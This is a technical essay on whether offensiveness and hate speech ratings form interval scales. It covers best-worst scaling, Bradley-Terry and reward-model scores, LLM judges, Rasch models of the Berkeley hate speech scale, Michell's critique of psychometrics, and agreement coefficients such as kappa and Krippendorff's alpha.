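*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) scored the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments using best–worst scaling, which avoids the roughly 18 million questions needed to compare every pair. Annotators saw four comments at a time and picked the most and the least offensive, which settles five of the six pairs. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and the researchers asked six people to judge each set. A comment's score is the share of judgments that picked it as most offensive minus the share that picked it as least offensive, so scores run from −1 to 1.

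Hada and colleagues then split the annotations into random halves 100 times and scored the comments separately from each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. This shows that the method is reliable, but not that its intervals are equal. Counting wins compresses the ends of a scale. Comments at 0, 1, 2 and 3 logits would win 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of their comparisons with a comment at 0 logits, so equal steps in logits become steps of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Best–worst counts have a similar ceiling, because a comment that annotators always pick as most offensive cannot score above 1. A comment's score also depends on the other comments in the collection, so the same comment would score lower if the others were more offensive.

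### Comparisons by language models

Bradley–Terry scores from human comparisons can also serve as a yardstick for automated judges. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used three collections of American political texts that people had already compared in pairs:

| Attribute | Texts | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 334 survey answers | 6,489 |
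| Negativity towards candidates | 935 campaign advertisements | 9,489 |
| Grandstanding | 3,499 statements in congressional hearings | 38,348 |

The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the human comparisons, then tested how well five open-weight language models could reproduce those scores for 100 texts from each collection. When a model simply wrote a number from 1 to 9, its answers bunched at a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

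Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, can smooth out the bunching. If a model gives a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 8, the weighted score is 6.8. Licht and colleagues also had the models compare pairs of texts, and they fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons. The next table shows results for Qwen-2.5-72B, given five examples before each task, and for DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on all the available training comparisons. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the human scores, followed by the root mean squared error.

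| Method | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, comparing pairs | 0.84; 0.16 | 0.87; 0.19 | 0.56; 0.19 |
| Qwen, probability-weighted scores | 0.87; 0.20 | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.66; 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on comparisons | 0.91; 0.18 | 0.91; 0.19 | 0.78; 0.16 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that probability-weighted scores work at least as well as comparisons and cost less. Their results support the claim about performance fairly well for the order of the texts, but not for the size of the errors. With five examples, comparisons gave smaller errors than weighted scores for all five models on fear and grandstanding, and for two of the five on negativity.

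The size of the errors is imperfect evidence about intervals, because a judge that spaced every text correctly but scored them all 0.2 too high would still have an error of 0.2. Comparisons also have an advantage here, because the researchers applied the same Bradley–Terry formula to the models' choices and to the human ones. Still, a model can rank texts well and score them inaccurately. On negativity, Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same rank correlation as Qwen (0.90 against 0.92) but a much larger error (0.25 against 0.17).

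### What a reward model's score means

Licht and colleagues borrowed their fine-tuning method from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to be helpful. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, the difference between the two scores is the log odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences.

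Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts. A coding answer with a reward of 3 is not necessarily more helpful than a poem with a reward of 1. Licht and colleagues note that standard preference data are disconnected in this way. In their own collections, chains of comparisons connect all the texts.

The unit can also vary between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices reveal only the difference in reward divided by the amount of noise for that prompt. If a prompt is vague and people's choices are erratic, a large difference in helpfulness can look small. *MixDPO* (2026) observes that most training methods instead assume that choices are equally sensitive to reward for every annotator and prompt.

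When two chatbots answer the same prompts, subtracting one's score from the other's on each prompt cancels the arbitrary zeros, but the units can still differ between prompts. If chatbot A leads by 2 on a coding prompt and chatbot B leads by 1.5 on a poetry prompt, A is ahead on average. But if people's choices about poetry are twice as noisy as their choices about coding, B's lead is 3 in the units of the coding prompt, which puts B ahead on average.

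Khorasani and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating a noise level from each prompt's features. They combined this estimate with labels for how strong each preference was and a correction for length. A different reward model scored the resulting chatbot higher than one trained in the standard way in 65% to 68% of comparisons. The researchers don't claim to have recovered the true noise levels. Most of their prompts had only one pair of answers, which is too few to determine that prompt's noise level.

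Many data sets record only one choice for each pair of answers, so there is no percentage to convert into a distance. The reward model still gives every answer a number. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the distances between these numbers must then come entirely from how the model generalises from one comparison to another.

### Asking how much better an answer is

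Some researchers want to collect the strength of people's preferences as well as their direction. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method using only direction can always find the best model. Suppose one chatbot gives the better answer to a medical question and another to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on both judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their preference data are identical, so any training method that uses only those data must pick the same chatbot for both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

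Knowing the percentages would not solve this problem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would score the two improvements as about equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers said this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In a simplified experiment with 401 cases, training on the amounts selected the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In a more realistic experiment, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%). When the researchers weighted the cases by the amounts, the figures were 57% and 53%.

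Dollars have equal intervals, but the payments were hypothetical. The researchers also divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that the five labellers' preferences were equally strong overall. The amounts measure how much an improvement is worth rather than how much more helpful the answer is, and that worth depends partly on how much the question matters. A developer may still want to measure it.

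Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do. They are right if the task is to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. But reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, and averages depend on the intervals between rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between an action that is consistently mediocre and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, where the right choice depends on how bad the catastrophe is.

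A more practical objection is that people are not good at putting numbers on their preferences. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025) point out that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores. Verbal labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" avoid numbers, but someone still has to decide how far apart to place them. Khorasani and colleagues space such labels equally by default.

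Chittepu and colleagues suggest asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If an annotator prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then r(A) − r(B) should be larger than r(C) − r(D), where r is the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues infer similar rankings of preference strength from how quickly people choose or how many annotators agree. They note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences can determine the scores up to a linear transformation, which would make them an interval scale.

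A model can learn the order of answers without learning the distances between them. Chittepu and colleagues tested several training methods on data where language models had scored the answers, and treated the difference between two answers' scores as the true strength of preference. The method that best predicted which answer would win predicted strengths that were not linearly related to the true ones. Another version of their method predicted fewer winners correctly but reproduced the strengths better.

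Researchers can test whether people compare differences consistently, though von Kries would doubt that people can compare them at all. Suppose annotators find A's lead over B larger than D's lead over E, and B's lead over C larger than E's lead over F. Adding the two inequalities shows that A's lead over C must be larger than D's lead over F. The labels in Chittepu and colleagues' main experiments could not violate this condition, because the researchers produced them by subtracting scores. If human annotators violated it more often than chance errors would explain, no set of reward scores could represent their judgments.

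## Rasch models and the hate speech scale

Raters can also answer questions about one text at a time instead of comparing it with others. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, turns such answers into latent scores in logits, the unit of Bradley–Terry scores. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. In his model, a pupil's chance of answering a test question correctly depends only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. To score texts, researchers put a comment in the pupil's place and an item such as "is this comment insulting?" in place of the test question:

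log odds of "yes" = θ − δ

Here θ is the comment's latent score and δ is the item's difficulty. An item is difficult if only extreme comments are likely to get a "yes", so "does this comment call for genocide?" is harder than "is it insulting?" A comment with a score of 1 has even odds of a "yes" on an item of difficulty 1. On an item of difficulty 0, its odds are 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

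The subtraction lets us compare two comments without knowing the item's difficulty. If exactly one of them gets a "yes", the odds that it is the first comment are e^(θ₁ − δ) divided by e^(θ₂ − δ). The difficulty cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model is true, the distance between the two comments is the same whichever item is used to compare them. Rasch's followers prefer his model to its rivals mainly because of this invariance.

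### Strict and lenient raters

A pupil's wrong answer is wrong whoever marks it, but two people can disagree about whether a comment is insulting. In the late 1980s John Linacre added the rater to Rasch's model. In his many-facet model, which also handles graded answers such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree":

log odds of category k rather than k − 1 = text score − item difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

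Suppose an item has three categories and thresholds at −1 and 1. If a text's score equals the item's difficulty plus the rater's severity, the rater chooses the bottom, middle and top categories with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. If the text's score is 1 logit higher, the probabilities are 6%, 47% and 47%.

The next table shows how often two raters would say "yes" to two comments, on an item whose difficulty and single threshold are both 0.

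| | Lenient rater (severity −1) | Strict rater (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment A, score 2 | 95% (3 logits) | 73% (1 logit) |
| Comment B, score 1 | 88% (2 logits) | 50% (0 logits) |
| Difference | 7 points (1 logit) | 23 points (1 logit) |

The gap between the comments in percentage points is three times as large for the strict rater as for the lenient one, but it is 1 logit for both because each rater's severity is subtracted from both scores. Correcting for severity can also change which comment looks more hateful. If only the strict rater had seen A and only the lenient rater had seen B, B would look more hateful in the raw answers, at 88% against 73% for A.

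To estimate severity, researchers need raters whose texts overlap. If two raters share no texts, and no chain of other raters connects them, low ratings from one could mean that the rater is strict or that the texts are mild. The model also gives each rater only one severity. If someone is strict about racism and lenient about sexism, subtracting their average severity would leave their ratings of racist comments too low and of sexist comments too high.

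### Items with different slopes

Rasch models assume that every item separates mild from extreme texts equally sharply. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, drops this assumption:

P(category k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

The boundary b_k is the latent score at which this probability reaches 50%, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises with the score. Suppose one yes-or-no item has a discrimination of 1 and a boundary of 0, and another has a discrimination of 3 and a boundary of 1. A mild comment with a score of 0 gets a "yes" 50% of the time on the first item and 5% on the second. An extreme comment with a score of 2 gets a "yes" 88% of the time on the first item and 95% on the second. The second item is therefore harder than the first for the mild comment but easier for the extreme one, so the items have no fixed order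 of difficulty.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) rejected the graded response model for this reason when they built a hate speech scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They wanted the scale to keep its meaning when someone later replaced the items or the raters.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, instead let discrimination vary between items. They wanted to know how much a judge's scores depend on trivial changes to its prompt, and a model that gives every prompt the same discrimination would rule out one possible effect of those changes in advance. They treated four versions of each prompt as four items: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and boundaries,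 while a text's latent quality is the same for all four. They applied the method to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A judge has to pass two tests before Choi and colleagues compare it with people. First, the amount that latent quality varies among texts with the same score must hardly change across prompt versions (a coefficient of variation below 0.1). Second, more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality must reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. A judge could pass both by making the same mistakes every time, since the four prompts differ only superficially. So although the tests can detect an unstable judge, passing them doesn't show that a judge's scores have equal intervals.

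### Building the hate speech scale

Kennedy and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to measure hate speech on an interval scale, as temperature is measured. They point out that a weather forecast of "hot, with 55% probability" would sound absurd, yet classifiers report hate speech this way. They began with a theory that divided the scale into eight levels, and collected example comments for each. The last column below gives the score, in logits, that one example from each level eventually received.

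| Level | Kind of speech | Score of one example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Support for genocide | 2.69 |
| 4 | Threats or calls for violence | 2.55 |
| 3 | Dehumanisation | 1.51 |
| 2 | Hostility | 1.18 |
| 1 | Bias | 0.90 |
| 0 | Neutral | −0.50 |
| −1 | Support for a group | −2.99 |
| −2 | Counterspeech, which answers hate speech | −0.82 |

Raters first said whether a comment was about a group defined by, for example, race, religion or gender. If it was, they answered ten items about it rather than placing it on one of these levels. Nine items had five response options, and the other was a plain question about hate speech. The model then estimated each item's difficulty.

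| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the sentiment negative? | −2.62 |
| Is the comment disrespectful to the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack the group or defend it? | −1.10 |
| Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 3.11 |

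The comments came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so the researchers used a preliminary model to find likely examples and aimed for equal numbers at all eight levels. They selected about 50,000 comments and recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Each rater saw 20 new comments and 6 reference comments from across the range. Each group of four new comments went to four raters, so every new comment received four ratings, while each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200. The shared comments connected all the raters in one network, with at most six links between any two raters or comments, so the model could estimate every rater's severity on one scale.

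Kennedy and colleagues then removed almost a third of the raters, leaving 7,619. Some had almost never noticed that a comment was about a group, and others had failed checks on their location or speed. The researchers also dropped raters whose answers were much more random or much more regular than the Rasch model predicts. Each remaining rater had to be consistent but did not have to agree with the others, because the model predicts that raters who differ greatly in severity will often answer the same question differently.

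The researchers also merged some response options because raters had trouble telling neighbouring options apart. The nine five-option items and one yes-or-no item originally allowed 38 different total scores, and merging reduced that to 33. In a Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about the text in a rater's answers, so a rater who answers all ten items can place a comment at only 33 points on a scale that runs from about −8 to 5.

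### How many levels the scale can separate

The reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, which means that 94% of the variance reflects differences between comments and 6% is error. A standard formula converts reliability into the number of levels a scale can separate, counting levels as distinct if they are three standard errors apart. The ratio of true spread to error is √(0.94 / 0.06), or 3.96, and the number of levels is (4 × 3.96 + 1) / 3, or 5.6. The scale can separate five or six of the theory's eight levels.

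The reference comments led to a similar number of levels. Average scores rose from level to level as expected, but hostility and dehumanisation had similar averages, and so did violence and genocide. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair, which would leave six levels.

The reliability of 0.94 is high partly because the study deliberately included a wide range of comments. The scores had a standard deviation of about 2.06 logits, which at that reliability implies a typical error of about 0.5 logits. On a forum where the true differences between comments were half as large, the same error would give a reliability of about 0.80. The model also raises the reliability by treating a rater's ten answers as independent evidence, although some items nearly repeat each other. Answers about insult and disrespect had a correlation of 0.89, and answers about violence and genocide had a correlation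 of 0.93. The researchers plan to use a model that allows for this overlap, which they say would give a more accurate estimate of reliability.

The scale distinguishes comments much better than a yes-or-no question does. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech had a correlation of 0.60 with the comment's score on the scale, so it explained 36% of the variance in scores. Once all the raters say "yes", that share can't rise, however extreme the comment.

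### The comparison with Perspective

Kennedy and colleagues also trained language models to predict the hate speech score from the text, and compared them with Perspective API. (Jigsaw, which ran Perspective, helped fund the study.) The hate speech score had a correlation of 0.655 with Perspective's toxicity score and 0.423 with its score for attacks on identity. The researchers' best model by this measure, based on RoBERTa, reached 0.843. It predicted the answers to the ten items, then converted them to a score with the Rasch model. A version that predicted the score directly did about as well, at 0.839, but could not show which of the ten answers had produced a high score.

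Perspective was at a disadvantage in this comparison because RoBERTa was trained on the same raters' answers, while Perspective was trained on other people's answers to other questions. Toxicity is also a different attribute from hate speech, since obscenities about traffic may be toxic without being hate speech. The gap of almost 0.2 shows that toxicity scores are a poor substitute for this scale, but not that Perspective measured toxicity badly.

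The correlations are also weak evidence of equal intervals. Suppose a classifier predicted every hate speech score exactly but converted it to a probability with the logistic function. Equal steps in its output would not be equal steps in logits. But if the scores were normally distributed around 0 with the spread in this study, the correlation between the output and the scores would still be about 0.97.

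### What equal logits mean

Judging by the item difficulties, the step from insulting a group to dehumanising it seems almost as large as the step from dehumanising it to calling for violence. Insult is at −0.94 logits, dehumanisation at 0.61 and violence at 2.22, so the steps are 1.55 and 1.61 logits. Most readers probably couldn't say how the two steps compare without these figures.

The same data support a very different answer. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, replaces every Rasch score with its exponential, so that subtraction becomes division:

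odds of "yes" = e^θ / e^δ

Exponentiating the scale leaves the probabilities the same, as it does with Bradley–Terry strengths. On the exponential scale, insult is at 0.39, dehumanisation at 1.84 and violence at 9.21, so the second step is about five times as large as the first. Any other order-preserving transformation would fit equally well, provided the researcher changed the formula for the response curve to match.

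Whether we average logits or their exponentials can change which of two chatbots looks more hateful. Suppose one chatbot wrote the genocidal and supportive examples from the table of levels, and the other wrote the biased and neutral ones. In logits, the averages are −0.15 and 0.20, so the second chatbot looks worse, because the first one's supportive comment offsets its genocidal one. With exponentials, the averages are 7.4 and 1.5, so the first looks worse.

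Two arguments favour logits. The first comes from Susan Embretson, a psychometrician (a specialist in the theory of psychological tests) whom Michell quotes. She notes that a given interval always means the same change in the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1 logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 2.7 anywhere on the scale. This is true and often useful, but it only makes the scale an interval scale of how raters answer. It does not show that these intervals are equal amounts of hatefulness.

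The second argument is that only a linear transformation keeps the formula additive, which is why Perline, Wright and Wainer could treat the Rasch model as additive conjoint measurement. Here the two factors are the comment and the item. An additive formula therefore requires logits, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But conjoint measurement gives no reason to prefer the additive formula to the exponential version, which multiplies the factors. Both arguments also require the data to follow the additive rule.

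None of this matters for a platform that only has to decide which comments to remove. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, part of a debate about simple test totals, similarly argues that decisions based on test results are often yes-or-no or need only a rough ordering.

### Whether good fit is evidence

In 2000 Michell called psychometrics a "pathological science". He accused psychometricians of assuming that abilities and attitudes are quantities, never testing that assumption, and disguising their failure to test it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004) that this is a fair criticism of researchers who merely add up answers, but not of those who use item response theory. Item response models make predictions, and researchers regularly reject the models when those predictions fail. Each of these tests also tests the assumption that the attribute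 is a quantity.

However, a test of a Rasch model also tests many other assumptions. The model can fail because the items measure two attributes, the response curve has the wrong shape or an item is badly worded. Borsboom and Mellenbergh think this is normal, since scientists can never test a hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that scientists can still blame a failure on one assumption if they trust the others. In the textbooks he checked, psychometricians never blamed the assumption that the attribute is quantitative. They typically discard the items that fit badly, and almost any model will fit if they discard enough.

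The hate speech study is partly open to this criticism. All ten items passed the usual test of fit, with values between 0.85 and 1.19 (1 is ideal, and 0.7 to 1.3 is acceptable). Their estimated discriminations, between 0.87 and 1.12, were close to the equal values that a Rasch model requires. This is better evidence than most toxicity scores have. But the researchers had already removed raters who didn't fit the model and merged response options to improve the fit, so the final figures are not an independent test. They also deferred the question of whether the items work the same way for all kinds of comment. Scores on Twitter, for example, were lower than on the other platforms, and one explanation they consider is that raters interpret the items differently there.

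The Rasch model can even fit data that contain no information about distances. *Measurement and Mind* describes a simulation in which 1,000 people answered ten questions, each getting a question right exactly when their ability exceeded its difficulty. These answers depend only on the order of the abilities and difficulties, not the distances between them. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the answers with random ones. A standard test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the answers were random, and accepted it when about 65% or more were.

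Part of the explanation is that noise makes any test less likely to detect a bad fit. Purely random answers also fit a Rasch model in which everybody has the same ability. Reliability fell steadily as the noise increased, so a researcher who checked both fit and reliability would not mistake random answers for good measurement. The Berkeley study's reliability of 0.94 rules out mostly random data, but it doesn't rule out an attribute that is only ordinal.

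### The Rasch paradox

Suppose the hate speech items were yes-or-no questions, and raters were equally severe and answered without any randomness, saying "yes" whenever a comment's score exceeded the item's difficulty. Comments at 1 logit and 2 logits would both get a "yes" for insult (difficulty −0.94), a "yes" for dehumanisation (0.61) and a "no" for violence (2.22). Any two positions between 0.61 and 2.22 would explain these answers equally well. With more items, a researcher could put more comments in order but still couldn't measure the distances between them. The psychologist Louis Guttman described scales of this kind in the 1940s.

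Under the Rasch model, the first comment gets a "yes" for violence 23% of the time and the second 45%. These percentages place them 1 logit apart. The distance appears in the data only because raters are inconsistent, so it would disappear in an error-free experiment. Michell calls this the Rasch paradox, because reducing error normally makes measurement more precise. He compares it to an astronomer who sees planets around a distant star through a haze. If the planets disappear when the haze clears, the haze probably produced them.

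He also complains more generally that psychometricians "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least". They get distances by assuming that random error follows a logistic curve. If the shape of the error is unknown, he argues, the answers give only an order, unless the data also satisfy the conditions of conjoint measurement.

Psychometricians have disagreed about whether the paradox exists. Klaas Sijtsma argued in 2012 that it doesn't. Stephen Humphry replied in 2013 that it can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, answered that the paradox appears only when psychometricians confuse the properties of formal models, ideas about how people respond to items, and the data those people produce. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*,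 insisted that the paradox is genuine.

Noise can carry information about distance. A scale that shows only whole kilograms will read 3 for parcels of both 3.2 and 3.4 kilograms. If vibrations add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 kilograms, the first parcel will read 4 about 16% of the time and the second about 37%. Someone who knows the size and shape of the error can calculate the 0.2-kilogram difference from these percentages. So it isn't absurd that distances become harder to find when the noise stops. But Michell is right that the calculation depends on knowing the error. The scale's owner can measure the error using standard weights, but nobody has comments of known hatefulness to use in the same way.

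### What would settle the matter

The psychologist Andrew Kyngdon objected that a Rasch model does not represent observed relations between things, because it works with probabilities, which nobody can observe. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agree that a good fit does not automatically establish a conjoint scale, but they reject the claim that a Rasch model can never provide one. In their view, whether a model does so depends on what counts as an observed relation, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

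The objection is much weaker when each comment has many ratings. Four ratings give only a rough estimate of the probability of a "yes", but 500 ratings estimate it with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The reference comments in the Berkeley study had at least that many. A set of comments with as many ratings on yes-or-no items would allow a direct test of double cancellation, the condition that one trade-off between comments and items must follow from two others. If raters see the comments at random, differences in their severity don't invalidate the test, because averaging over raters changes the shape of the response curve but an additive rule stays additive.

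Michell shows which comparisons matter in such a test. A hateful comment should get more "yes" answers on an easy item than a mild comment gets on a hard one, so that result is evidence only of order. The informative comparisons are between a more hateful comment on a harder item, such as violence, and a milder comment on an easier item, such as dehumanisation. Kyngdon ran similar tests in 2011 on reading data that fitted a Rasch model. According to *Measurement and Mind*, the data satisfied the cancellation conditions only under specific circumstances.

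A realist about the attribute may not mind if the test fails. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that intelligence could be a real quantity even if one question were harder than another for bright people and easier for everyone else. The additive rule would then be false, although both questions would still measure intelligence. Similarly, hatefulness could have equal intervals that no additive model reveals. But a researcher who takes this position can no longer use the fit of a Rasch model as evidence for equal intervals and needs some other reason to believe they exist.

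Michell thinks the best reason would be a theory of the attribute that predicts distances as well as order. Sijtsma also wants theory to come first, but he rejects Michell's reliance on conjoint measurement. According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, he thinks taking conjoint measurement seriously would bring psychological research to a halt. The eight levels of hate speech predicted only an order. To predict distances, a theory would have had to explain, before anyone saw the figures of 1.55 and 1.61 logits, why dehumanisation should lie about halfway between an insult and a call for violence.

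## What agreement among human raters shows

The Berkeley researchers who built the hate speech scale wanted raters to be consistent, but not necessarily to agree with one another. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that earlier research on hate speech mostly judged a data set by how well its raters agreed. Many data sets do badly by that standard. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 for raters who had read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for two expert moderators. On both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Neither can show whether hatefulness has equal intervals.

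### What the coefficients calculate

Cohen's kappa compares the share of texts on which two raters agree, p_o, with the share p_e on which they would agree if each used the labels as often as before but at random:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two moderators each call 20 of 100 comments toxic, and give the same label to 84 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. If each had called 50 comments toxic, the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. The coefficient therefore depends on how common toxic comments are in the sample, as well as on the moderators. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.)

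Kappa in its basic form counts every disagreement as equally bad, whether the raters are one category apart or four. Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the data, regardless of text. The three usual versions use different definitions of distance.

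| Version of alpha | Distance between two different ratings |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Always 1 |
| Ordinal | The number of ratings in the data that fall between them, plus half of those in the two categories themselves |
| Interval | The difference between the two numbers |

When researchers choose the interval distance function for Krippendorff's alpha, they assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, so the resulting alpha doesn't test whether the intervals are equal.

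The intraclass correlation takes the same assumption for granted, since it works with variances. Let V_t be the variance due to differences between texts, V_r the variance due to raters' different averages, and V_e everything else. The coefficient has two common forms:

consistency = V_t / (V_t + V_e)
absolute agreement = V_t / (V_t + V_r + V_e)

The first form ignores a constant difference between raters and the second counts it as disagreement.

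### Agreement and spacing

Suppose a lenient rater gives four comments the toxicity ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a strict rater gives the same comments 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give a comment the same rating, but the difference between any two comments' ratings is the same for both raters.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Alpha, nominal | −0.12 |
| Alpha, interval | 0.71 |
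| Alpha, ordinal | 0.73 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |

The same eight ratings can show worse-than-chance agreement under one coefficient and perfect agreement under another. Adding 1 to each of the strict rater's scores makes them identical to the lenient rater's, so if the lenient rater's scores form an interval scale, the strict rater's do too.

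Suppose two raters share a rubric in which 1 is polite, 2 is a mild insult, 3 is a harsh insult and 4 is a death threat. They rate one comment of each kind and agree every time, so every agreement coefficient is 1. If the true toxicities are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the last step is eight times as large as each of the others, but the coefficients are still 1. Agreement between raters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal intervals.

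When raters disagree on some items, interval alpha does depend on the spacing between categories, but it is a poor guide to the right spacing. Suppose the second rater gives the harsh insult a 4 instead of a 3. Alpha is 0.93 with the categories numbered 1 to 4, but 0.65 with the true values of 0, 1, 2 and 10, because the one disagreement now spans a large distance. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 and 3 raises alpha to 1. A researcher who chose the spacing with the highest alpha would therefore merge whichever categories raters confuse, in this case harsh insults and death threats.

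### Generalisability theory

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalisability theory in the 1960s and 1970s because reliability depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to, such as other raters or other days. The researcher has several people rate the same texts, ideally twice, and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. Suppose the results for a toxicity rating are:

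| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts | 0.50 |
| Raters' overall severity | 0.20 |
| Raters' lasting disagreements about particular texts | 0.20 |
| Changes in a rater's answer from one occasion to the next | 0.10 |

A single rating then has a reliability of 0.50, since half its variance comes from the texts. The average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or 0.91, because averaging divides the variance from all three unwanted sources by ten. The average of ten ratings of each text by one person has a reliability of only 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01), or 0.55, because repetition reduces that person's momentary errors but not the effects of their severity and personal views.

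Calculating these figures requires assuming that the raters are a random sample from some population, so the researcher has to say which one. The figures also depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. If two raters' scores differ by the same amount on every output, the square roots of those scores will differ by varying amounts, and some of the variance will move from the second row of the table to the third.

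### Which disagreements a change of scale can repair

Random error occurs when the same rater gives the same text a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday. Changing the scale doesn't remove it, but collecting more ratings reduces it. A difference in severity between raters is easier to correct. Adding a constant to one rater's scores corrects it if the difference is constant on the rating scale, and the severity parameter of a many-facet Rasch model corrects it if the difference is constant in logits.

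A difference in order is more serious because no order-preserving transformation can remove it. Suppose one moderator always finds a sarcastic put-down more toxic than a sentence full of swearing, and another always finds the reverse. Each may have a good scale, but they don't share one. Averaging ratings from both kinds of rater gives a result that depends on how many of each the researcher recruited, and recruiting more of both doesn't bring it closer to a shared toxicity score.

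Raters can also put the texts in the same order but space them differently. Multiplying one rater's scores by a constant helps if all the gaps differ by the same factor, but often they don't. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that researchers usually correct human scores by shifting them, or by shifting and rescaling them, and that people's judgments often violate the assumptions behind both corrections. Their own measures test only whether a rater's higher scores go with more severe violations, as judged by trained raters or by the rest of the crowd. These measures don't assume equal intervals, but the underlying model still assumes that every rater's perception rises with one true severity. Someone who ranks the texts differently for good reasons will therefore get a low score, just as a careless rater would.

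### Sorters with strong opinions

In the early 1930s, Hinckley's *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* tested whether sorters' own opinions distort a Thurstone scale, using 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. The scale values from white students hostile to Black people correlated at 0.980 with those from sympathetic white students and at 0.935 with those from Black students. Hinckley concluded that the sorters' attitudes did not affect the scale values.

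Even high correlations are weak evidence about spacing, but Hinckley also checked that the plots were close to straight lines. However, he had first discarded everyone who put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming they were careless, and he noticed that this bunching was especially common among the Black students.

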